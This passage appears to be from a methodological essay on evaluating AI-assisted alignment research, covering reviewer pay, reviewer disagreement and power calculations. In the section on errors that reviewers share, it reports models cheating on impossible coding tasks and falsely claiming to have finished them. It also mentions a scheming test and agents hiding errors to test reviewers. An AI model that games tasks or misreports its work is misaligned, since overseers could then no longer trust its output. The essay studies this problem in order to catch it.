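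No money depended on these ratings, and people might read more carefully if it did. But a reviewer who wants a bonus can easily learn that longer reviews help. Padding a review would not by itself distort a study's scores, though it would take time the reviewer could have spent checking the evidence. A bonus also gives reviewers a reason to break the rule against pasting outputs into an AI model.

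Authors would be poor judges of reviews of their own papers, though the Alignment Journal's proposal mentions them, along with editors and other reviewers, as people who might assess a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings in which the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people other than the authors, but authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher. If authors decided the bonus, reviewers would have a financial reason to write favourable reviews.

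Independent judges avoid that problem, but they can still be inconsistent. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither rated them equally, they disagreed about which was better 28 to 32% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. So the ratings contain real information, but a bonus based on one person's opinion depends partly on chance.

If a member of the study's own team decides the bonuses and hopes to find a benefit from AI, they may sincerely think that a reviewer who praised the AI-assisted reports was more perceptive. The person who judges the reviews should therefore not know who wrote them or which condition each output belonged to. Hiding the reviewers' names also addresses the Alignment Journal's worry that editors will be generous to their friends, though it won't always work in a field where people recognise each other's arguments.

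It's simpler to pay a flat fee and withhold it only if the review is late or clearly careless, as Biology Open does. A reviewer who has done a decent job then gains nothing by padding it. Under ResearchHub's *Peer Review Guidelines*, the platform pays $150 in its own digital currency for up to two reviews of a paper, and its editors choose the best ones, so someone can write a competent review and get nothing. That is much riskier in a small field, because a team with only 36 candidates needs to keep their goodwill.

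Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another would be worse still for an experiment. The Alignment Journal's organisers raised the idea of splitting a pot of money according to what the other reviewers think of each review. This might benefit a journal if it makes reviewers more thorough. But in a study, reviewers who know their colleagues will judge them may give the score they expect others to give, and the team would mistake their agreement for accuracy.

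A team that wants to reward care could plant errors in one output and pay reviewers a bonus for finding them. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older medical study in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors gave somewhat higher ratings to the reviews that found more of them. Counting the flaws found would avoid the bias toward long reviews, but each reviewer would use one review on an output that provides no evidence about AI assistance. This method would also work better for proofs and experiments than for conceptual work, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

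### People whom money attracts, and people who cannot take it

Pay may change who reviews even if it barely changes how many people do. The Unjournal's *Evaluation (refereeing)* lists reasons for paying that include fairness to people whose employers don't credit them for refereeing and access to a wider range of expertise. Kunst makes a similar argument about researchers in poorer countries. In alignment, $300 probably means more to an independent researcher between grants than to a well-paid employee of an AI company, so a paid panel might have fewer ties to the companies but also less experience. This is a guess, and the team should record each reviewer's employer and seniority to see what kind of panel it gets by paying.

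Some good reviewers can't accept money. According to the Alignment Journal's organisers, they include most government employees, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. In the 2025 headcount, the institute's 50 staff made up about half of everyone listed under evaluations, so offering payment might not help a study of evaluation reports recruit about half of the obvious candidates.

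The Alignment Journal planned to let such reviewers send their fee to a nonprofit of their choice. Its organisers admit that this is a much weaker incentive, though it keeps reviewers anonymous. They also warn that paying for travel in return for reviews generally doesn't avoid the rules, because US tax and visa law still treats it as compensation.

Crediting reviewers publicly costs nothing, but it reveals who they are. ODYSSEY's reviewers could sign the summaries they wrote or leave them anonymous, and The Unjournal gives its evaluators the same choice. Publishing reviews does not seem to slow reviewers much. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* found that average review times at five journals rose from 28.2 to 30.4 days when the journals began publishing reports, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for changes over time.

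For a study, the greater risk is that reviewers may soften a harsh verdict on a colleague's work if they expect to sign it, which would distort the scores. The team can reduce this risk and still give reviewers most of the credit by thanking them all by name after the study, without linking anyone to particular scores. With a panel of nine, authors could still make good guesses about who gave which scores.

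Kirgis and colleagues offered co-authorship of their study to the researchers who graded their AI agents' papers. Academics value co-authorship more than an acknowledgment, but it makes the reviewers' names public and gives them a stake in the result, since a striking finding will bring them more attention than an inconclusive one. A team that offers co-authorship should do so on terms that don't depend on the findings, and should collect all the scores before anyone sees the overall results.

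Reciprocal reviewing, in which authors review one another's work as they did at the first ILIAD conference, needs no money and can keep reviewers anonymous. However, authors will know that their reviewers are among the other authors, which leaves few candidates in a study of 12 people. In an experiment, reviewers would also know which condition they had worked in, and might rate work done the same way more favorably.

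JMIR Publications, a medical journal publisher, has a looser version of the same exchange. Since February 2026, reviewers who opt in have earned 90 points per qualifying review, which they can put toward the cost of publishing in its journals later. A one-off study can't offer reviewers a similar reward.

For government staff, the most practical offer may be working time. If the AI Security Institute agreed to let five people spend two working days each on a study, they could review without using their own time, and only their employer would need to know. The Alignment Journal's organisers think that some researchers should spend up to a quarter of their working hours on reviewing, which their employers would have to approve. A team would therefore need to ask managers as well as reviewers early on.

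## How much expert reviewers disagree

Even if a team recruits nine qualified reviewers, pays them properly and hides the authors' names, the reviewers will still give the same report very different scores. Averaging the scores removes some kinds of disagreement but not others, so the team needs to know what determines a score.

### The parts of a rating

A simple statistical model treats each rating as the sum of three parts. Shared quality is the average score the output would get if every suitable reviewer rated it. Reviewer leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. Review noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread graph, a bad mood or a personal dislike of the method.

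Here are some invented scores for four reports:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Report B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Report C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Report D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Reviewer 1's average score is 6 and the overall average is 5, so this reviewer's leniency is +1. Report B averages 6, so we would expect Reviewer 1 to give it a 7. Reviewer 1 gave it a 5, which leaves −2 as noise. Anyone who saw only Reviewer 1's scores would think B, C and D were equally good, although the other two reviewers clearly prefer B to D.

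Three reviewers are too few to measure these parts accurately. Report B averaged 6, but three other reviewers might have given it an average of 5.

### Reliability, and what more reviews add

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from shared quality. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variances of independent parts add up, so if shared quality has a variance of 0.9, leniency 0.3 and noise 1.8, the total is 3.0 and the reliability of a single review is 0.9 / 3.0 = 0.3.

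Averaging several reviews of the same output leaves the variance of shared quality alone but divides the other two by the number of reviews. With three reviews, 2.1 shrinks to 0.7, and reliability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Reviews per output (*r* = 0.3) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
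|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The first two extra reviews add 0.26, and the next six add only 0.23. With nine reviews per output, the hypothetical panel could cover only seven outputs, compared with 21 at three reviews each.

Reliability is also the correlation we should expect between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size, so we can estimate it by having two panels judge the same work.

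### When two committees judged the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice tested how much reviewers disagree by sending the same submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as conference chairs in 2014, using about a tenth of the submissions, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In that version, the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

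| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 26% | 23% |
| The same, if committees had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The 50% figure that drew attention in 2014 overstates how much reviewers disagree. A paper near the acceptance threshold can get opposite decisions because of a tiny difference in reviewers' enthusiasm. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted such near misses as agreement, the share of opposite decisions in the 2021 data fell from 23% to 16%.

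The correlations are more useful for planning a study. If each committee gave every submission three reviews, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single review had a reliability of about 0.3 in both years. The figure would be slightly lower if many submissions had four reviews. Neither paper makes this calculation.

Cortes and Lawrence reached a higher estimate by fitting a model to all the conference's scores. They put the variance of shared quality at 1.28, leniency at 0.24 and the rest at 1.27, so half the variation is subjective once leniency is removed. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but their 50% describes single reviews, and three such reviews per committee should have produced a correlation of about 0.75. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which would make their scores more alike than independent scores.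 The lower estimate is safer for planning.

### Evidence from grant review

Grant reviewers have sometimes agreed even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers, and concluded that an application's outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research.

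However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so none of them was bad. Reliability falls when the outputs are similar in quality, because the same amount of reviewer error is then larger relative to the differences between them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show in *When zero may not be zero* that reliability estimates of zero are quite likely when researchers look only at the best applications. Across the full range of NIH applications, they found a reliability above 0.6. That figure is probably for the average of about three reviews, in which case a single review would have a reliability of at least 0.33, close to the NeurIPS figure.

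Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with each proposal getting about 26 reviews instead of the usual three. The proposals varied more in quality than those in Pier and colleagues' study because half were early versions that the NIH had turned down, although it later funded revised versions of all of these. Forscher and colleagues estimated that a reliability of 0.5 would require 12 reviewers per proposal.

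*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent study, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

| | Reliability of one review | Reliability of three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, from the correlations above | about 0.3 | 0.55–0.58 |
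| Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| NIH proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Funded NIH applications (Pier and colleagues) | 0 (95% interval 0–0.14) | 0 (0–0.33) |

None of these figures comes from alignment research. A reliability of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for finished reports of mixed quality, but a study that screens its authors and gives them all similar questions may get reports of similar quality. Reliability will then be lower, which would make it hard to say which report is best. A comparison of conditions would be less affected because it needs only the averages, though the team would still need more ratings if they were noisier.

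Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

Reviewers also seem to agree more about bad work than about good work. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers as highlights, and only three papers were on both lists. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones, regardless of the reviewers' expertise. Part of that gap exists because top scores are rare, so two reviewers seldom both give one by chance. Still, a panel will probably notice more easily if AI assistance prevents bad reports than if it turns good reports into excellent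 ones.

Discussion among reviewers can produce agreement without improving accuracy. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on four mock NIH panels, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, because each panel had converged on its own view. A study team should therefore collect all scores before reviewers talk to one another, since three reviews given after discussion may provide little more information than one.

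### Agreement on AI and human research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They report 66.0% on the same measure for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment.

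Si and colleagues suggest that ideas are harder to judge than finished papers because they have no results. That is plausible, but group size also differed. Each idea had only two to four reviews, so each half contained one or two people, while a NeurIPS committee had at least three reviewers for nearly every paper. A larger group's average score varies less, so larger groups would agree more often even if the individual reviewers were no better.

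The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much the ideas themselves differed. Si and colleagues did not publish such an estimate, so what follows is an original back-of-the-envelope calculation. If every idea were equally good, averaging *k* reviews would divide the variance of the scores by *k*. If ideas differ, the variance shrinks less. With *S* as the standard deviation of single reviews and *M* as that of the ideas' average scores, the share of variance that lies between ideas is roughly

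(*k* × *M*² / *S*² − 1) / (*k* − 1)

For the overall score, this gives:

| | Reviews per idea (*k*) | *S* | *M* | Share between ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 2.43 | 1.90 | 1.16 | −0.07 |
| AI ideas | 2.22 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| AI ideas picked by hand | 2.22 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 0.06 |

A true share cannot be negative, so the negative estimate for human ideas just means that the data show no consistent differences between them. The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that AI ideas vary in quality and human ideas do not. With 49 ideas per condition and two or three reviews of most of them, each estimate could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The formula also assumes that every idea had the same number of reviews, but the number varied. The average of the three estimates, about 0.1, is a better guide than any one of them, and it suggests that ratings of short proposals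 are less reliable than ratings of conference papers.

### Error or a difference of opinion

A reviewer may give a low score because they misunderstood the report, or because they understood it and think the whole research agenda is a dead end. Both count as noise in the model, but the team should treat them differently.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of each committee what the other committee had written about papers the two had decided differently. In 48% of the responses, respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The responses covered fewer than half of the papers with split decisions. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier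 work that the other had missed. Others were sincere disagreements about how much the paper contributed.

Reading more carefully would not remove the second kind of disagreement. In a survey of authors at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers well. Specialist reviewers at the Norwegian funders disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Perhaps specialists see more to disagree about, though they may also have been given the most difficult applications.

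Averaging reviewers' scores works well when disagreement comes from many small, independent mistakes, because these tend to cancel, but it works badly when only one reviewer finds a serious flaw. Two reviewers might give a proof 7 while a third, who has noticed that a key step fails, gives it 2. The average is 5.3, even though the third reviewer is right. The team should then ask the other two to check the step, and record any revised scores separately from the originals.

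When reviewers differ in opinion, there may be no correct score for their average to approach. Suppose again that AI assistance leads authors to run more experiments and prove fewer theorems. If six empirical researchers on the panel prefer the AI-assisted reports by one point and three theorists prefer the unassisted ones by one point, the panel finds a benefit of 0.33 points. With six theorists and three empirical researchers, it would find a harm of 0.33 points. Adding reviewers in the same proportions would only give a more precise measure of what that mixture of people prefers. The team should report the two groups' averages separately, since the split between them is a more useful finding than a small overall benefit.

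Separate scores for soundness and importance help show which of the two a panel disagrees about. Reviewers can often settle disagreements about soundness by checking, but disagreements about importance are harder to resolve. Forscher and colleagues estimated that it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on a proposal's significance, compared with 12 on its overall impact. Cortes and Lawrence also recommend separate scores, so that organisers can decide together how much each quality counts instead of leaving reviewers to apply their own weights.

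### Errors that reviewers share

Averaging more reviews reduces independent errors but not errors that all the reviewers share. Suppose each reviewer's independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and every reviewer also overrates polished reports by half a point. Averaging nine reviews reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.18, but polished reports still score half a point too high in both averages.

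This problem doesn't show up in reliability statistics, because any agreement between reviewers counts as agreement about quality. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. They suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may reveal little about the proposal.

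An error that reviewers share biases the comparison only if it affects one condition more than the other. This could happen if Bowkis and colleagues are right that human judgement is systematically flawed on some alignment tasks, and that training on human approval leaves AI agents with the mistakes people miss. One such task is deciding what a test of a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might, for example, save a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model can see that it is being tested. In many fields, later experiments would expose such errors, but in alignment the first clear sign could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

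The claim about human judgement is the easiest to accept in general and the hardest to measure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. This example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but not how often alignment reviewers do. The plagiarism that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found is more relevant, but they found it because they were looking for it. Ordinary reviewers therefore missed it because of their instructions and the time available, which a team could change.

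There is less evidence that AI mistakes concentrate where reviewers are weak. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of cases. These figures show that models can produce misleading work, but not that experts would miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The two agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had errors of this kind, since the human graders and the AI reviewer spotted many of the same flaws. That counts against the strongest version of the argument for the models tested, but the sample is only two papers, and the flaws reviewers found don't show how many they missed.

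It is also unclear how far the argument applies to AI-*assisted* work. A human author will remove some of the AI's mistakes, which should make the reports better. But alignment researchers will mostly remove the mistakes that alignment researchers can see, so the panel may tend to miss those that remain.

A modest difference in hidden errors could change a study's conclusion. If 20% of AI-assisted reports and 10% of unassisted ones contain a serious flaw that nobody notices, and noticing it would lower a report's score by three points, the study overstates the benefit of AI by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. If the measured benefit were 0.2 points, the true effect would be a harm of 0.1 points.

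More reviewers from the same community won't correct this, and an AI rater may miss the same errors as the model that helped write the report. Where the work allows it, rerunning an experiment or checking a proof by computer can reveal errors that every reader missed. For conceptual work, a team can at least test whether its reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group direct an agent to hide errors in research papers while another group tries to find them. If reviewers miss most of the hidden errors, their high scores are weak evidence of soundness, even when all nine agree.

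## Calculating power when reviewers and outputs are both few

Before recruiting anyone, a team with a rough estimate of how much reviewers disagree can calculate the smallest difference its study could detect. The usual mistake is to count every review as an independent observation.

### Why reviews are not independent observations

If 12 AI-assisted reports get three reviews each, the team has 36 ratings but only 12 reports. An analysis that treats the ratings as independent counts one talented author's report three times as evidence that AI assistance helps.

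Psychologists have the same problem when participants rate photographs of faces from two groups. The researchers want to know about faces in general, but the result may hold only for the few they chose. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that analyses that ignore the variation among faces produce far too many false positives. In a study of alignment research, the reviewers correspond to the participants and the outputs to the faces.

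Si and colleagues analysed their scores in three ways. They compared individual reviews, then each idea's average score, and finally each reviewer's average score for AI ideas with the same reviewer's average for human ideas. The table shows how far the AI ideas were ahead, with p-values in brackets:

| | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, agent's picks | 0.80 (below 0.01) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.94 (below 0.01) |
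| Excitement, agent's picks | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.01) |
| Overall score, agent's picks | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.14 (1.00) | 0.24 (0.36) |
| Overall score, hand-picked AI ideas | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.01) |

The agent's ideas are rated significantly more exciting than the human ones when each review or each reviewer is treated as one data point, but not when each idea is. The same is true of the overall score for the hand-picked ideas. Only the novelty result is significant in all three analyses.

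The p-values exaggerate how much the analyses' results differ. Those in the first two columns include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (apparently five here, one for each type of score) because more tests give more chances of a fluke. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* describes the by-reviewer p-values as corrected too, but they look uncorrected. For example, the hand-picked ideas scored 0.08 points lower on feasibility, with a p-value of 0.74. If that p-value had been multiplied by five, the 65 reviewers' personal differences would need a standard deviation of less than half a point, which is implausible when most of them rated only one or two ideas per condition. Without correction, the three p-values for excitement would be about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01.

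Counting reviews separately did little harm here because most ideas had only two or three reviews and the ideas differed little in measured quality. This choice mattered more in the follow-up study, where each finished project had four or five reviews and the human projects' overall lead was significant only when reviews were counted separately.

Averaging by idea is safer, but it ignores that the same reviewer scored several ideas. The by-reviewer analysis doesn't account for how an idea's quality affects all the scores it receives. A mixed-effects model handles both problems by estimating the difference between conditions together with the variation among outputs and among reviewers. *ScholarEval* (2025), which had experts compare AI tools for evaluating research ideas, used such a model instead of a t-test because each person had contributed several ideas.

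Accounting for which rater gave each rating usually makes the evidence look weaker. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared ways of simulating human ratings of AI outputs. P-values rose when the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. On one dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when a different group of raters handled each batch.

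### The variance of the measured difference

Suppose each reviewer rates equal numbers of AI-assisted and unassisted outputs. Let *n* be the number of outputs per condition, *k* the number of reviews per output and *R* the number of reviewers. The variance of the measured difference between conditions is then

2 × V_output / *n* + V_reviewer-by-condition / *R* + 2 × V_noise / (*n* × *k*)

Its square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

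V_output is the variance in shared quality among outputs in the same condition. When a team averages *n* outputs, the good and bad ones partly cancel, so the variance of the average is V_output / *n*. The comparison subtracts one condition's average from the other's. Because the two averages are independent, their variances add, which is why the formula has a 2. The number of reviewers doesn't appear in this term because adding reviewers would measure the quality of the 12 AI-assisted reports more precisely, but wouldn't change the chance that the team happened to get 12 good ones.

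V_noise is the variance of the review noise. Each condition has *n* × *k* ratings, so the noise in its average has a variance of V_noise / (*n* × *k*). Comparing two averages again doubles this, so the term is 2 × V_noise / (*n* × *k*). It is the only term that shrinks when the same reviewers write more reviews of the same outputs, for example four per report instead of three.

V_reviewer-by-condition measures how much reviewers differ in their preference for one condition. One reviewer may score AI-assisted work a point higher than unassisted work of the same shared quality, while another scores both the same. Each reviewer has one such difference, and the study averages *R* of them, so the term is V_reviewer-by-condition / *R*, with no factor of 2.

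Reviewer leniency isn't in the formula because it cancels. If a reviewer scores everything one point too high and rates four outputs in each condition, both conditions' totals rise by four points. Leniency would not cancel if each reviewer saw only one condition. If it made up a fifth of the total variance and nine reviewers were split into groups of four and five, it would add 0.2 / 4 + 0.2 / 5 = 0.09 to the variance, which is more than the sum of the three terms in the example below.

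The formula adapts one that Judd and colleagues give for studies in which every participant rates every target and each target belongs to a single condition. Their online power calculator takes V_reviewer-by-condition divided by four, because they measure each person's preference as a distance from the midpoint between conditions, which is half the full difference.

The formula treats both outputs and reviewers as samples from larger groups. A team that only wanted to know what these nine reviewers think could drop the reviewer-by-condition term. If it also only cared about these 24 reports, it could drop the output term too, but it would then learn only which set of reports was better, not whether AI assistance contributed to the difference.

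It also assumes that the outputs are independent, which fails if the same person writes several of them. Suppose each author writes two reports in the same condition, and half of V_output comes from differences in authors' skill. Twelve reports per condition then come from only six authors, and the output term grows by half. A team can easily overlook this dependence in a small field, where authors are as scarce as reviewers.

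### A study with 72 reviews

Suppose nine reviewers rate 24 reports, 12 per condition, and each report gets three reviews. That makes 72 reviews, so each reviewer rates eight reports, four from each condition. For example, three groups of three reviewers could each rate a different set of eight reports.

It is convenient to measure everything in standard deviations of single ratings, so that the total variance is about 1. The example assumes:

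- 0.3 for V_output, in line with the reliability of conference reviews
- 0.05 for V_reviewer-by-condition
- 0.5 for V_noise
- 0.2 for leniency, which cancels

The three terms are then

2 × 0.3 / 12 + 0.05 / 9 + 2 × 0.5 / 36 = 0.050 + 0.006 + 0.028

The unrounded total is 0.083, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.29.

The minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors. A result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of repeated studies to reach it. In the example, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.289 = 0.81 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8.

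This is a large effect by the usual convention. The agent's lead on novelty in Si and colleagues' first study, a well-known result, was only about 0.45. A team that treated the 72 reviews as independent would calculate that it could detect a difference of 0.66, which is too optimistic. If it then analysed its results in the same way, its false positive rate would be about 11% instead of 5%. If all nine reviewers read all 24 reports, that rate would rise to about 30%, because the number of ratings treated as independent would triple while the number of reports stayed the same.

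The figure of 2.8 is also slightly too low for a small study. It assumes that the team knows the standard error, but the team has to estimate it from the same few reports and reviewers. If the estimate is too small, an ordinary difference will look significant. The t distribution allows for this with a higher threshold. That threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the noise.

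The differences between nine reviewers provide eight degrees of freedom, and 24 reports in two conditions provide 22. The standard error depends on both sources, so Judd and colleagues use the Satterthwaite approximation, which combines their degrees of freedom according to how much each source contributes. In the example, this gives about 16 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.0 and the minimum detectable difference from 0.81 to 0.86. If differences between reviewers contributed most of the standard error, the degrees of freedom would be closer to eight and the multiplier would be 3.2. The figures below use 2.8 for simplicity, so they are slightly optimistic.

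### What more reviewers or more outputs would change

With unlimited reviewers for the same 24 reports, the second and third terms would fall to zero. The first would stay at 0.05, giving a standard error of 0.22 and a minimum detectable difference of 0.63. The study would therefore still miss a medium-sized effect of 0.5 more than 20% of the time, the usual limit.

The team gets the same improvement if the nine reviewers still write 72 reviews but spread them over 36 reports per condition, with one review per report. The output term falls to 2 × 0.3 / 36 = 0.017, while the other two terms don't change. But this requires writing 72 reports instead of 24.

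These results depend on the assumed variances. The next table changes them and gives the minimum detectable difference for the original study and for both alternatives:

| Assumption | 72 reviews of 24 reports | Unlimited reviews of 24 reports | 72 reviews of 72 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reports more alike (V_output 0.1, V_noise 0.7) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Reports more varied (V_output 0.5, V_noise 0.3) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
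| Reviewers equally lenient (leniency 0, V_noise 0.7) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Reviewers split over AI-assisted work (V_reviewer-by-condition 0.3) | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

High reliability does not guarantee a sensitive comparison. In the third row, reviewers agree more about which reports are good, but the original study is less sensitive than before. The extra agreement comes with larger differences between reports, and 12 reports per condition are too few to average them out. With one review per report, the same total variation has the same effect whether it comes from the reports or from review noise, so the last column is the same in the first three rows.

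Short proposals may resemble the second row. Si and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to proposal scores and estimated a variance between ideas of 0.41 for novelty and 0.26 for the overall score, about 14% and 8% of the variance of single ratings. Extra reviewers would therefore help more in a study of proposals than in one of finished reports.

Leniency is harder to estimate. In the same model, it accounted for about a quarter of the variance in novelty scores, but Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for it would barely reduce disagreement among grant reviewers. This uncertainty matters little in a balanced design, since the worst case in the table is 0.86 instead of 0.81.

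The value for V_reviewer-by-condition is the least certain. The experiments at NeurIPS and the grant funders did not compare AI-assisted with unassisted work, so they provide no estimate of it. Si and colleagues allowed the effect of AI to differ between topics but not between reviewers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) had members of the public rate the novelty of product ideas from people and from GPT-4, with 20 ratings per idea, and its model let the difference between the sources vary between raters. The raters found the human ideas slightly more novel. But consumers' ratings of product ideas are weak evidence of how much alignment researchers would disagree over AI-assisted reports.

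A value of 0.05 means that reviewers' personal differences have a modest standard deviation of about 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 points for single ratings. In the earlier example of a panel split between six empirical researchers and three theorists, the value would be about 0.3, as in the last row. A team that expects such a split should plan for 0.3.

A small pilot study gives poor estimates of these numbers. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of AI models that clean up code recovered from compiled programs, projected its power from the variation among its first five items. The next items varied more, so the smallest effect the study could detect at 12 items was larger than projected. With five independent values, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A team is better off taking values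 from larger studies and checking how much power its plan would have under pessimistic ones.

### The ceiling on power

The limit of 0.63 is an example of a general result. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) examines designs in which a sample of participants responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words or faces. It shows that when several participants see the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises power only toward a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and can be low.

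In the 72-review study, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 is 41%. With the same 24 reports, adding reviewers can raise it to at most 61%. Judd and colleagues write that many researchers find this surprising because they assume that enough participants will guarantee adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one area of psychology in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets.

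A fixed number of reviewers also limits how small a difference the study can detect. If nine reviewers could read unlimited reports, only the term V_reviewer-by-condition / *R* would remain. The minimum detectable difference would then be 0.21 with the original variance of 0.05, and 0.51 with a variance of 0.3. So if reviewers mostly agree about AI-assisted work, having too few reports limits the study much more than having too few reviewers. But if reviewers are split, nine are too few regardless of how many reports they read.

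Leaving one of the samples out of the analysis does not avoid the ceiling. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on planning experiments in psychology and neuroscience, points out that when a model omits variation between items, that variation ends up in the other variances and can make the power estimate less accurate.

A team can get past this limit on power only by enlarging the sample that causes it or by changing the design so that less of the variation affects the comparison.

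### What Si and colleagues' study could detect

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* contains enough data for a simple version of this calculation. For the overall score, the human ideas' averages had a standard deviation of 1.16 and those of the agent's picks 1.34, with 49 ideas in each condition. These averages already include both real differences between ideas and review noise, so there is no need to separate the two. The standard error is

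√(1.16² / 49 + 1.34² / 49) = 0.25 points

Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.7 points before any correction for multiple tests. Correcting for five tests raises the threshold for significance, which increases the minimum detectable difference to almost 0.9 points. The observed difference was 0.14 points.

If the true difference were also 0.14, a study of this size would detect it less than 10% of the time, even without the correction. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,250 ideas per condition. At $300 per human idea, the writers alone would cost $375,000. Few people would care about a difference of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.6 points, which includes differences that would matter.

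This calculation ignores differences between topics and differences between reviewers in how much they favour AI ideas. The mixed-effects model gives almost the same estimate for the overall score (0.137) but a larger standard error of 0.29, probably because it lets the effect of AI vary across the seven topics. With that standard error, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.8 points even before correction.

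On novelty, however, the AI ideas led by 0.76 points in the by-idea analysis, almost exactly the minimum detectable difference of 0.75. Si and colleagues had enough ideas to detect a difference of that size, but not one much smaller. They acknowledge that they lacked the power to settle the questions about overall quality and feasibility.

For alignment, these are sobering figures, because few of its subfields could supply anything close to 79 reviewers and 49 ideas per condition.

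### What low power does to a significant result

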